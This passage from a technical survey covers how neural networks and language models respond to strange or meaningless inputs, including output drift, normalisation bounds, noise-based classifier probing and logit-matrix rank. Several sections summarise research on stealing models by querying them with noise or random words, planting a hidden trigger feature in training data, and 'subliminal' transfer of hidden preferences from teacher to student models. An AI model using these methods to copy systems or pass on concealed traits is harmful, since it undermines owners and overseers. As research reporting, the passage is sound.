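By contrast, Kang and colleagues found in 2023 that, across eight datasets, networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution as test inputs became easier to tell apart from the training inputs. This solution is the single output that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, moving towards it usually means giving a much less confident answer. In the networks that predicted a mean and a variance instead of a class, the predicted variance rose on inputs less like the training data, so the outputs don't all simply shrink towards zero.

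In their explanation, each layer multiplies the incoming activations by its weights and then adds its biases. Training aligns the weights with the directions in which activations from ordinary inputs usually point. Activations from a strange input point partly in other directions, which the weights barely pass on, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The biases don't depend on the input, so they still contribute to the output.

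Suppose a classifier is trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs, and its "cat" logit minus its "dog" logit equals 0.85 plus a signal from the picture. A clear photograph of a dog might contribute −5, making the probability of "cat" less than 2%. If a strange picture contributes only −0.1, the probability of "cat" is 68%, close to the 70% share of cats in training.

Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated handwritten digits and degraded photographs. In later layers, activations shrank as the inputs moved further from the training data, and a smaller share of them lay in the weights' main directions. Setting a late layer's input-dependent signal to zero gave an output close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on photographs showed the same trends when given sketches.

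The accompanying theorem covers part of this explanation. It applies to deep, wide ReLU networks without biases that sort inputs into two classes and are trained in infinitesimal steps. Training pushes each weight matrix in these networks towards passing on a single direction. If a set of inputs produces activations with almost no component along that direction in even one layer, the network's output for them is small. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that strange inputs have this property, which their measurements support but the theorem doesn't prove. A separate result covers networks with a bias in the last layer. This bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes, so it matches the default only if those examples have about the same class balance as the full training set.

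The exceptions fit the explanation. In a digit classifier, adversarial inputs produced stronger activations than ordinary digits did, and the outputs moved away from the default. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as researchers added speckles to the images. The researchers suspect that it had learned in training to treat uneven texture as wrinkles and applied the same rule to the speckles.

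The evidence for text is more limited. Only one of the datasets, a set of Amazon product reviews, contained text, and its "strange" inputs were readable reviews by other customers. To make the difference larger, the researchers kept only reviews that the model had misclassified. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have brought the outputs closer to the default.

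### Larger is not the same as stranger

The theorem of Hein and colleagues covers inputs that grow without limit in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs whose content changed but whose numerical values stayed in the normal range. The same network's predictions can therefore become certain on the first kind of input and return to its default on the second.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If a strange picture produces an output of 0.01, the same picture with every pixel value multiplied by 1,000 produces an output of 10. Kang and colleagues exclude such large inputs from their theorem by limiting inputs to a length of at most 1.

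Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings similarly. They attribute the drift to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation and softmax, and limit their claim about runaway outputs to networks that predict unbounded numbers without normalisation. Softmax can't be enough on its own, though, because it still allows a probability to approach its maximum of 1.

Every token has a fixed embedding, so users can't scale up a language model's input. They can only move it further from the training data by writing more unusual text. The work on default behaviour is therefore more relevant to language models than the theorem about rays.

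### Symbols absent from training

Neither line of work deals with inputs made of symbols that never appeared in training. Suppose a network learns that AA, GG and LL are good words while AG and LM are bad, and then has to rate YY and YZ. Most people would immediately call YY good and YZ bad. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper proved in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) that many networks can't make this distinction.

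Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be a relabelling that swaps Y and Z in the second position of a word and changes nothing else. The theorem has two conditions:

- τ(D) = D. This holds because no training word contains Y or Z.
- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Relabelling both the training data and the test word must leave the rating unchanged.

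Since τ turns YY into YZ, it follows that

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

Whether the second condition holds depends on how the letters are turned into numbers. In a one-hot encoding, each letter is a list of 26 numbers with a single 1 in its own position. Swapping Y and Z then only swaps two positions, and random starting weights favour neither position. For networks trained by the usual gradient methods, the equality applies to the distribution of ratings over random starts, so a particular network may still rate YY above YZ.

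The same researchers had tested this in an earlier paper, *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020). They trained networks with one to three hidden layers on the matching words AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, and repeated the experiment 40 times. With one-hot encoding, the ratings of words containing Y and Z showed no discernible pattern. With a code that gave each letter three 1s in random positions, the networks rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though not perfectly. Unlike one-hot encoding, this code lets letters share positions, so weights fitted to other letters also affected the response to Y.

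Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, give a more general account of how training on some inputs changes the output for others. They start from a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020:

output after training = starting output − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K(x, xₙ) · ℓ′ₙ dt

The sum runs over the N training examples and the integral over training time. ℓ′ₙ is the slope of the loss on example n with respect to the network's output. K(x, xₙ) measures how much the outputs for x and xₙ depend on the same weights. If K is zero for every training example, the output for x stays at its random starting value. Guo and colleagues extended the formula to training on random batches of data. They link failures of extrapolation to inputs whose outputs depend on combinations of weights that didn't affect the outputs for the training examples.

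Transformers partly escape the identity-effects theorem. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) contrasts them with fully connected networks, which it proves cannot distinguish unseen tokens after training, even though there are weights that would do so. A transformer uses the same embedding for a token in every position, so a relabelling must swap Y and Z everywhere, which turns YY into ZZ rather than YZ. The theorem then implies that YY and ZZ get the same ratings on average, but the transformer can still rate YY above YZ.

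The argument also applies to glitch tokens. If two tokens never appeared in training and their starting embeddings came from the same random distribution, training could not have given one a meaning that the other lacks. Any difference between the model's responses to them must come from their random starting values. A string such as "xq7#vv" is different because it usually splits into tokens that appeared in training and so have trained embeddings.

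### When extrapolation is stable

Work since 2025 has broadened the known conditions for outputs to stay under control far from the data. Many of these results involve *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. This removes differences in overall size, so (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network limits the network's average output for every possible input. The average is over random starting weights, and the network must be infinitely wide and fully trained. They also proved that, for ReLU networks without normalisation, some training sets make the average output grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training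 chooses the weights, because they showed that a normalised network can have other weights that fit the data equally well but produce unlimited outputs.

They then tested small, finite networks on a dataset of 45,730 protein structures. They trained the networks on proteins with smaller surface areas and used them to predict a structural measurement for proteins with larger surface areas.

| Network | R² on smaller proteins | R² on larger proteins |
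|---|---|---|
| With layer normalisation | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Without normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |

Normalisation helped here because it prevented extreme predictions. Ziomek and colleagues don't claim that bounded predictions are generally correct. When the target continued in a straight line, their normalised networks levelled off and were wrong.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, established when extrapolation can also be accurate. Their result covers functions of many variables that are holomorphic, which is a strong form of smoothness. Training inputs have every variable between −1 and 1, and test inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box. If the box is wider by a factor ω in every direction, the main condition is

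(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

B is the sum of one number per variable, and each number is smaller the smoother the function is in that variable. The total roughness allowed is ε. The number p, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the error falls with more data. At p = 1/2, the error is roughly proportional to one over the number of training examples. For the same p, widening the box by a quarter requires B to be below ε/7, and doubling it requires B to be below about ε/51.

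The function may also be smoother in some variables than in others, and the box can then extend much further in the smoother ones. The guarantee holds for specially constructed families of networks. It suits physical calculations better than text, and one of the test cases was the weight of an aircraft wing.

### How much carries over to transformers

Transformers normalise their activations repeatedly, usually including just before they compute the logits. Apart from learned scaling factors, the normalised vector always has a length equal to the square root of its number of entries, which is 128 for the 16,384 entries in Llama 3.1 405B. Each logit is a weighted sum of those entries with fixed weights, so no input can push it beyond a fixed limit. Other work suggests similar limits in earlier layers. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) includes a result that transformer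 layers keep bounded embeddings bounded. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much activations grow in trained transformers, depending on where the normalisation sits.

The unlimited growth described by the ray theorem therefore can't occur in such a model. Its predictions can still be nearly certain, because a gap of ten between two logits is enough. Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers inherit the extrapolation limits of the feed-forward networks inside them, but their claim about runaway outputs excludes normalised networks.

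Kang and colleagues found the same trends towards a default in image networks with layer normalisation, even though normalisation restores weak activations to full strength. This may be because normalisation rescales the signal and the bias together, so a signal that is small beside the bias stays small beside it. Some language models have no biases in most of their layers, however, so a constant answer from them would need another source.

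In at least one case, normalisation improves extrapolation in transformers. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly to carry out the power method, a procedure for finding the main directions in data. The proof covers test inputs from different distributions from the training data, provided each column of numbers has length 1. Without normalisation, the error still shrinks with each repetition, but at a slower rate that further training can't improve.

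*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the less confident a language model is about the next token, the closer its output is to the overall frequencies of tokens, which are the optimal constant solution for text. It also identifies individual units that move the output towards or away from those frequencies. The measurements used a text corpus, so they show that the model has a mechanism for defaulting to those frequencies, but not that gibberish triggers it.

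In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to questions on unfamiliar subjects were split evenly between B and C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers came close to an even split between B and C. The model's default answers therefore came from the unfamiliar examples, not from the training set as a whole.

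Rewards could change the default too. When a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, random guessing among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions if declining to answer was also penalized 3 points, and to decline if there was no penalty for it.

All of these questions were in ordinary English and were unfamiliar only because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues did not test inputs that differ in form from the fine-tuning data, but they expect such inputs to produce nonsensical responses.

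## Experiments that query networks with noise

Even a network's nonsensical answers can carry information about what it has learned. Researchers have given trained networks meaningless inputs, such as images of random pixels or strings of random words, and pooled thousands or millions of the answers. Pooling can reveal patterns too faint to see in any single answer.

### Averaging the noise behind each answer

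White-noise analysis comes from research on vision in people and animals. An experimenter shows a subject images of random pixels, asks which of two things each image contains, and averages the images that drew the same answer. If the subject's choices depended on certain pixels, those pixels stand out in the average.

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) applied the method to image classifiers. Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network, which scans images for local patterns, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. It classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. They then gave it a million noise images of 28 by 28 pixels, grouped them by the digit the network assigned, and averaged each group. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits, but the network classified most of the noise images as 8.

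A linear classifier with two classes shows why this can work. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. If the pixel values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the images with a positive total have the average

0.8σ · w/|w|,

where w is the list of weights and |w| is its length. The average therefore shows the same pattern as the weights. Nobody could see this pattern in a single noise image, because an image of 784 pixels has a length of about 28σ. Averaging n images shrinks the random remainder to about 28σ/√n, or 0.28σ for 10,000 images, which is well below 0.8σ. Borji and Lin's averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images in total.

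The formula also holds for an untrained classifier with random weights, so the averages should show some pattern even without training. To test whether the pattern matches the training data, Borji and Lin used the ten averages as a classifier. They multiplied each test digit by each average, pixel by pixel, and chose the average with the highest total. This gave the right answer for 25.8% of test digits, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.1% for averages of the real training images.

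In the same experiment with logistic regression, a linear classifier, the noise averages didn't look like digits at all, yet they classified 47.6% of real digits correctly. So whether people can recognise an average is a poor guide to how much information it contains.

Borji and Lin also planted a feature in the training data by adding a small cross to the top-left corner of half the zeros and relabelling those images as ones. The noise averages for the resulting network showed a strong signal in that corner. This is good evidence that how a network classifies noise reflects what that particular network learned, including things that an ordinary test set would not reveal.

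The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour photographs, the averages did not resemble their classes, but they still classified 23.7% of real images correctly. Averages of the training photographs classified only 28.7% correctly. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the best accuracy was 0.18%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. One ImageNet network, DenseNet-201, assigned all of its million noise images to two classes. This resembles the drift towards a constant answer, but Borji and Lin recorded only the top class, not the network's confidence in it.

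### Copying an image classifier with noise

Averaging discards most of the information in the answers. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, used more of it by training a new network to reproduce an existing network's answers to noise. They generated 600,000 images of random black and white pixels and recorded the probabilities that the original network gave to each class. They trained the copy, which had almost the same design as the original, only on these images and probabilities, then tested both networks on real images.

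| Dataset | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.03% | 95.93% |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 94.79% | 81.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.16% | 75.31% |
| notMNIST (printed letters) | 88.62% | 10.47% |

The digit network gave 6 the highest probability for only 198 of the 600,000 noise images, but the copy was also trained on the probabilities of lower-ranked digits. The network's outputs on noise must have contained most of the information needed to tell digits apart.

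Spreading answers to noise evenly over the classes doesn't guarantee a good copy. On notMNIST, the original network spread its answers more evenly over the ten letters than the other networks did over their classes, yet its copy labelled nearly every real letter "e".

The kind of noise also mattered. In shorter runs on MNIST with about a tenth as many images, the copy reached 11.72% when pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 98.02% when neighbouring pixels tended to match. Roberts and colleagues suspect the second kind works better because neighbouring pixels in real images are also related. If so, the noise that worked best was also the noise closest to the training data.

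### Copying a language model with random words

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with text. The original models were versions of BERT, a Google language model that developers adapt to specific tasks. The queries were random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary. One began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the original model gave it a 76.54% chance of being a negative review.

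They trained a fresh copy of BERT on these queries and the original model's answers. For comparison, they trained another copy on text from Wikipedia and the original model's answers to it. Each copy in the table used as many queries as the original training set had examples.

| Task | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a film review is positive | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
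| Decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage (F1 score) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

The F1 score measures word overlap with the correct answer, and 100 is a perfect match. With ten times as many random queries, the copy's F1 score on the third task rose to 85.8. On the fourth task, always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, so even the copy trained on Wikipedia text had learned little.

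Tasks that compare two texts needed more than purely random words. For the second task, the researchers made the second "sentence" by replacing three words of the first. For the question tasks, they drew the question's words from the passage and put a word such as "what" in front. They built questions for the Wikipedia passages the same way, so no copy trained on a properly formed question. These inputs keep familiar words and some of the overlap in real examples, which makes them less strange than random tokens. Film reviews were probably the easiest case because single words such as "dreadful" are strong evidence of whether a review is positive.

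The copies also started with BERT's original training on English. Krishna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with QANet, a network with no earlier language training apart from ready-made word embeddings. It scored 79.5 when trained on real questions with BERT's answers, but only 55.9 with random words. So a network could learn much of the task from BERT's answers to nonsense, but it could learn far more from them if it had already been trained on English.

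In one variant, the original model's training data included questions that the passage didn't answer, and the model could reply that a question was unanswerable. It gave that reply to 97.2% of the random queries. A copy trained on the original's replies scored 26.6 on answerable questions, compared with 82.1 for the original. Training the model to give a default answer therefore removed most of the information from its responses to nonsense.

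### Learning digits from unrelated outputs

In the copying experiments, the network's outputs on nonsense inputs were still answers to the task, such as the probability that an image shows a 6. Cloud and colleagues removed this connection to the task in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned purpose.

The experiment has two stages:

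1. A network called the teacher learns to classify digits. Its training loss uses only the ten digit outputs, but the extra outputs depend on the same hidden layers and so change as well.
2. A second network, the student, starts from the same random weights that the teacher had before training. It learns to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs for images of random noise. It never receives a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs.

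*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student classified more than half of real digits correctly. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment with 100 different random starts. Accuracy averaged 55.28% and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) tested whether training on noise only improves a network's image processing in general. Madl trained teachers on scrambled labels, so that each kind of digit had the wrong name, and the students learned the same wrong names. The teachers' responses to noise must therefore have carried information about their particular labels.

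### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues supported the experiment with a theorem, which Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) restate in *Learning Through Noise*. In their restatement, if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a single training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst at a right angle to that direction.

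The reasoning is short if the student's loss is the squared difference between the outputs. Let δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and assume it is small. For a given noise image, let J be the table of numbers that says how much each extra output changes when each weight changes slightly. Because both networks started from the same weights, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step with step size η then changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The inner product of this change with the teacher's change is

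δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left the extra outputs for that image unchanged. If the teacher's change δ came from a single small step that reduced its error on digits, the student's step reduces that error too, or leaves it unchanged. Nothing in the argument requires the image to be meaningful.

A network with one hidden unit shows why it matters that the student and teacher have the same starting weights. Suppose the unit's value is w for a certain noise image, the extra output is 2w and the digit output is w. Training raises the teacher's w from 0.5 to 0.8, so its extra output rises from 1.0 to 1.6. A student with the same starting weights can match 1.6 by raising w to 0.8, which also gives it the teacher's digit output. Suppose another student computes its extra output as −2w. If that factor stays fixed, the student can match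 1.6 only by moving w to −0.8, which makes its digit output −0.8 instead of 0.8.

Real training takes many steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps reduced its error on digits about 78% of the time, but the directions for matching the teacher and for classifying digits were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the small shared component from each step, accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, which is chance level, but the student matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well as before. Two networks can therefore agree closely on noise without having learned the same thing.

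In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16% accuracy on digits, while those with different starting weights reached 9.52%. Madl also found chance-level results when the starting weights differed.

### Which weights have to match

Brockers and colleagues found that a student network needs to share only some of its teacher's starting weights, whereas Li and colleagues conclude that a shared start is strictly necessary. Brockers's team gave students new random weights in both hidden layers and kept the teacher's starting weights in the output layer. With enough extra outputs, these students still learned to classify digits. So did some students with a different number of layers or a convolutional design. When the researchers randomised the weights leading to the digit outputs, accuracy stayed at chance however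 many extra outputs there were.

The results are compatible if Li and colleagues' different start also changed the output weights. The student's digit outputs are never trained in this experiment, so they work only if the hidden layers arrange information in a way that suits the output weights. A near-copy of the teacher meets this condition automatically, but a less similar network can also meet it if it shares the teacher's output weights. A shared start isn't always sufficient either. Brockers and colleagues found that transfer collapsed in networks with very wide hidden layers, mainly because the weights leading to the student's extra outputs drifted during training.

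Li and colleagues found that students learned more from the teacher's extra outputs for random pixels than from those for MNIST digits. They suggest that noise activates a wider range of directions in the hidden layers than real digits do.

The amount of transfer can also be predicted from the student's first training step. Madl measured how closely this step matched the direction of the teacher's change. Across 54 kinds of noise, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's eventual accuracy on digits. For one new kind of noise, which Madl had expected to work badly, the measure predicted an accuracy of 0.815 and the student reached 0.825.

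### Random prompts in language models

A language model uses the same output layer for every subject, so its outputs don't divide cleanly into extra outputs and task outputs. Madl created a similar division by leaving one token out of the student's training loss. A teacher model learned to favour that token, for example "seven", and the student then trained on the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens after prompts made of random tokens. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, the student's probability for "seven" on ordinary prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

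This effect arose because the teacher's preference for "seven" had also raised the logits of tokens with similar output weights, including "six", "eight" and "nine". When Madl also left the 100 most similar tokens out of the loss, the student's probability for "seven" fell to 0.03. Leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency had no effect. Madl reports that the preference can pass between models this way without shared starting weights, because separately trained language models arrange their vocabularies in similar ways. The responses to random tokens followed relationships from ordinary language, as we would expect from inherited structure.

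Other experiments on language models use text that the teacher writes. Li and colleagues gave a 7-billion-weight model a hidden preference for cats and trained students on its responses to random gibberish. The students named the cat as their favourite animal in 63.1% of answers, compared with 3.2% without the hidden preference. The figure was 90.8% for students trained on responses to random numbers and 34.3% for those trained on responses to medical questions.

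Researchers disagree about what carries the preference in such text. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher acts much like a random network when writing the training data, which would explain why some earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a simpler signal in small Pythia models, which was how often each number appeared. When they replaced the teacher's number sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of models.

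Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was usually much weaker. Among students whose preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when the Pythia teacher and student came from the same model, but 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the training data differed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether skill at counting letters would transfer and found no measurable gain in a student from a different model family.

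### Agreement on nonsense

If models share a sub-language, they should give similar answers to questions in it. Krishna and colleagues tested this by training five question-answering models on the same data with different random seeds. On new real questions, the models' answers agreed closely, with an average F1 of 90.4. On random-word questions, agreement fell to 41.2, so much of each model's response to nonsense was specific to that model.

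Copies trained on queries that all five models answered similarly did better on real questions than copies trained on queries the models answered differently. Krishna and colleagues gave three people 20 random-word questions on which all five models agreed, and the participants' answers exactly matched the models' only 22% of the time. On real questions, they exactly matched the dataset's reference answers 77% of the time. The participants said they had mostly looked for words that appeared in both the question and the passage.

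Word overlap explains some of the agreement without any private code, and most of the remaining answers made no sense to the participants. The responses to noise were not arbitrary, since other networks could learn digits, film reviews and preferences from them. But responses can carry such information even if none of the strings has a meaning. None of these studies tested whether a nonsense string kept its effect, as words in a language would, when its parts were swapped for near-synonyms or combined with other strings.

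## Language models given random or shuffled text

Golowich and colleagues tested how well several language models' responses to some prompts could be calculated from their responses to others. They gave the models thousands of prompts and paired each with thousands of continuations.

### The logit matrix

They arranged the responses in a *logit matrix*. Each row stands for a prompt, and each column stands for a continuation plus one possible next token. The entry is the logit that the model gives to that token after reading the prompt and then the continuation. An invented example with four prompts and two continuations shows the idea:

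| Prompt | "is near the" + "sea" | "is near the" + "bank" | "was full of" + "boats" | "was full of" + "desks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harbour | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| The office | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| The port authority | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The ferry terminal | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The third row is half the first plus half the second. The fourth is three quarters of the first plus a quarter of the second. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others as weighted sums, so this matrix has rank 2.

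Low rank makes it possible to predict some entries from others. Suppose someone knows the first two rows but has seen only how the model completes "The ferry terminal is near the". The entries 3 and 1 give the weights ¾ and ¼. With these weights, they can calculate the entries 1 and −1 for "was full of" without running the model again.

If the matrix's columns cover only the token directly after the prompt, its rank is low in every modern language model, because the last layer computes about 100,000 logits from a few thousand activations. This limit doesn't apply to longer continuations, because two prompts can have the same logits for the next token and very different ones five tokens later. Low rank in the full matrix would therefore be a separate finding about the model.

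### Singular values and the threshold of one half

Real logit matrices are only approximately low-rank. Any matrix is a sum of components of rank 1, and each component has a size, its *singular value*. Keeping the r largest components gives the best approximation of rank r, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the other singular values. Golowich and colleagues found that the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), so the squared error is proportional to

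Σ i^(−2α), with the sum running over every i greater than r.

If α is above 1/2, this sum stays finite for an infinitely large matrix, so a fixed number of components can reach any chosen accuracy, however many prompts and continuations the matrix includes. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit as the matrix grows, and a fixed number of components covers a shrinking share of it. At α = 0.37, for example, covering half the sum always takes about 6% of the components, or roughly 60,000 for a matrix with a million rows.

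The largest matrices had about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, all from Wikipedia. To keep them manageable, the researchers included only the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. α was about 0.54 for the trained model OLMo-7B and about 0.37 for OLMo-1B before training.

Those two models differ in size as well as training, but *ReFoRM Reading Group* (Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026), a set of seminar slides, lists exponents for a single model, OLMo-1B, before and after training. The slides appear to use squared singular values, which doubles the exponents. Halving them gives 0.37 before training and 0.56 after. The halved exponents for trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Mamba families are between 0.56 and 0.57, even though Mamba isn't a transformer. Low rank therefore seems to come from training on text rather than from a particular architecture. In OLMo-1B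 it appeared early in training and then weakened slightly.

An exponent of 0.54 is a weak guarantee in practice. If the power law held exactly, about 9,000 components would cover half the total squared size of a matrix, however large, but covering 90% could take about 4 × 10¹³. However, Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of the fit, and it may account for a good part of a real matrix. The exponent is also close to the threshold of 1/2, and they note that it tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. The matrix of all possible strings is too large to build, so nobody can check directly whether its exponent is above 1/2.

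*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, reports a similar result. They measured the average error in the logits of OLMo2-1B for ranks from 5 to 500. The error was roughly proportional to rank^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. Their theorem about learning a model from its logits requires the error to fall much faster.

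### What exact low rank would imply

Golowich and colleagues proved that a model with exactly low rank is equivalent to a simple machine whose state is a short list of numbers. For each token it reads, the machine multiplies the state by a matrix that depends only on the token and its position. It then multiplies the new state by another matrix to get the next token's logits. Such a model would process nonsense with the same token matrices it uses for ordinary text, and the effect of a long string on the state would be the product of its tokens' matrices.

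Real models only approximate this machine, and most of the measurements used likely text. The follow-up paper defines a good approximation by its average error over text that the model tends to produce, except that the last token of each prompt and the next token are random. Inputs far from the training data have almost no weight in this average, so the approximation could fail badly on them without noticeably raising it. The two tests with shuffled text are more informative about such inputs.

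### Shuffled continuations

In the first test, Golowich and colleagues kept 10,000 real prompts and replaced about 5,000 real continuations with nonsense, made by randomly shuffling tokens across all the continuations. They then tested whether relations between prompts, such as "the port authority is half harbour and half office", still held in OLMo-1B.

For both nonsense and real continuations, the researchers computed the best approximation of a given rank. They then compared the two sets of relations using cosines, where 1 means that the sets share a direction and 0 means that the directions are perpendicular. A large fraction of the cosines were close to 1, far more than for random sets of the same size. Weighted sums that roughly cancelled out over nonsense continuations therefore usually did so over real ones too.

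The relations partly reflect subject matter. For instance, the row closest to that of a fragment about an airstrip in Nigeria belonged to a fragment about a Canadian air base. Many of the relations also appeared across trained models from different developers, but hardly any appeared in the untrained model.

The prompts in this test still contained readable text. A model given a passage about an airstrip followed by scrambled tokens can draw on the whole passage. The result shows that scrambled tokens don't erase or randomise the influence of the text before them, but it doesn't show what they do when there is no sensible text nearby.

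### Writing from shuffled prompts

The second test scrambled the prompts too. It used OLMo-1B and had three steps:

1. Take 40,000 fragments of Wikipedia, each between 8 and 30 tokens long, pool their tokens and deal them out again to make 40,000 nonsense prompts. Make 10,000 nonsense continuations in the same way.
2. Choose a readable target prompt and record the model's logits after the target followed by each nonsense continuation. Find one weight for each nonsense prompt so that the weighted sum of their rows comes as close as possible to the target's row.
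3. To write a token, run the model on all the nonsense prompts, add up their logits using the weights, apply softmax and sample. Attach the new token to the end of every nonsense prompt and repeat.

The researchers used 50 target prompts and wrote five continuations of 15 tokens for each. At every token they measured the KL divergence between the method's probabilities and those the model gives when it reads the target directly. The table gives the sums over the 15 tokens. The last column is for runs in which the 40,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations were unshuffled Wikipedia text.

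| Method | Shuffled text | Unshuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of other prompts | 4.95 | 2.85 |
| The same, with weights fitted only to the token right after each prompt | 14.41 | 10.79 |
| The model reading only the last five tokens | 17.56 | 17.77 |
| An earlier training checkpoint reading the target | 6.55 | 6.46 |

The weighted sum of responses to nonsense was closer to the finished model than the model's checkpoint from the end of its first training stage was. Most of the continuations stayed on topic. After a prompt about a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, one sample described it as "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". Another was ungrammatical, calling the station "a reading of a Victim News radio station", but was still about radio.

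The information about Oklahoma came from the weights. Step 2 runs the model on the target prompt 10,000 times, once for each nonsense continuation, so the method can't produce a response to a prompt that nobody has tried. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different model could supply the weights, and Mehrotra and colleagues list whether this is possible as an open question.

However, the weights can't simply store the answer. The researchers fitted 40,000 weights to about 500,000 logits, all measured after nonsense continuations, and the same weights then worked after readable ones. The new text explains part of this result, because every nonsense prompt ends with the tokens written so far. But the third row of the table shows that the last five tokens alone give poor predictions.

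The shuffled prompts were also more like ordinary text than they look. Shuffling destroys word order but keeps Wikipedia's word frequencies exactly, and 40,000 fragments contain roughly 760,000 tokens. Some prompts are bound to contain "radio", "station" or the names of American towns, and the fitting step can give those prompts large weights. The experiment didn't include prompts made of tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, which would have removed most of these familiar cues. The result fits inherited structure well, since the model combines the effects of familiar tokens in a regular way even when their order is meaningless.

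The researchers added up *responses* to nonsense prompts, using weights chosen to fit a target. They did not show that joining two nonsense prompts produces a longer string with the effects of both, which is what combination means in the coherence tests.

### A floor under randomness

Another possibility is that models respond to meaningless text with some fixed, bland distribution over tokens. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how far models' output distributions were from uniform, meaning equal probability for every token. The score is

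1 − H/log V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. A uniform distribution scores 0, and a distribution with all its probability on one token scores 1.

The main tests covered Gemma-2 27B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.3 70B. Their average scores were:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.268 |
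| Nonsense syllables, such as "bla mup ziq fon" | 0.286 |
| An instruction to be random | 0.308 |
| A short stub, such as "The" | 0.312 |
| Nothing | 0.314 |
| Ordinary text or code | 0.338 |

Hryszko concludes that 87% to 89% of the concentration in these models' outputs comes from the weights and not from the prompt.

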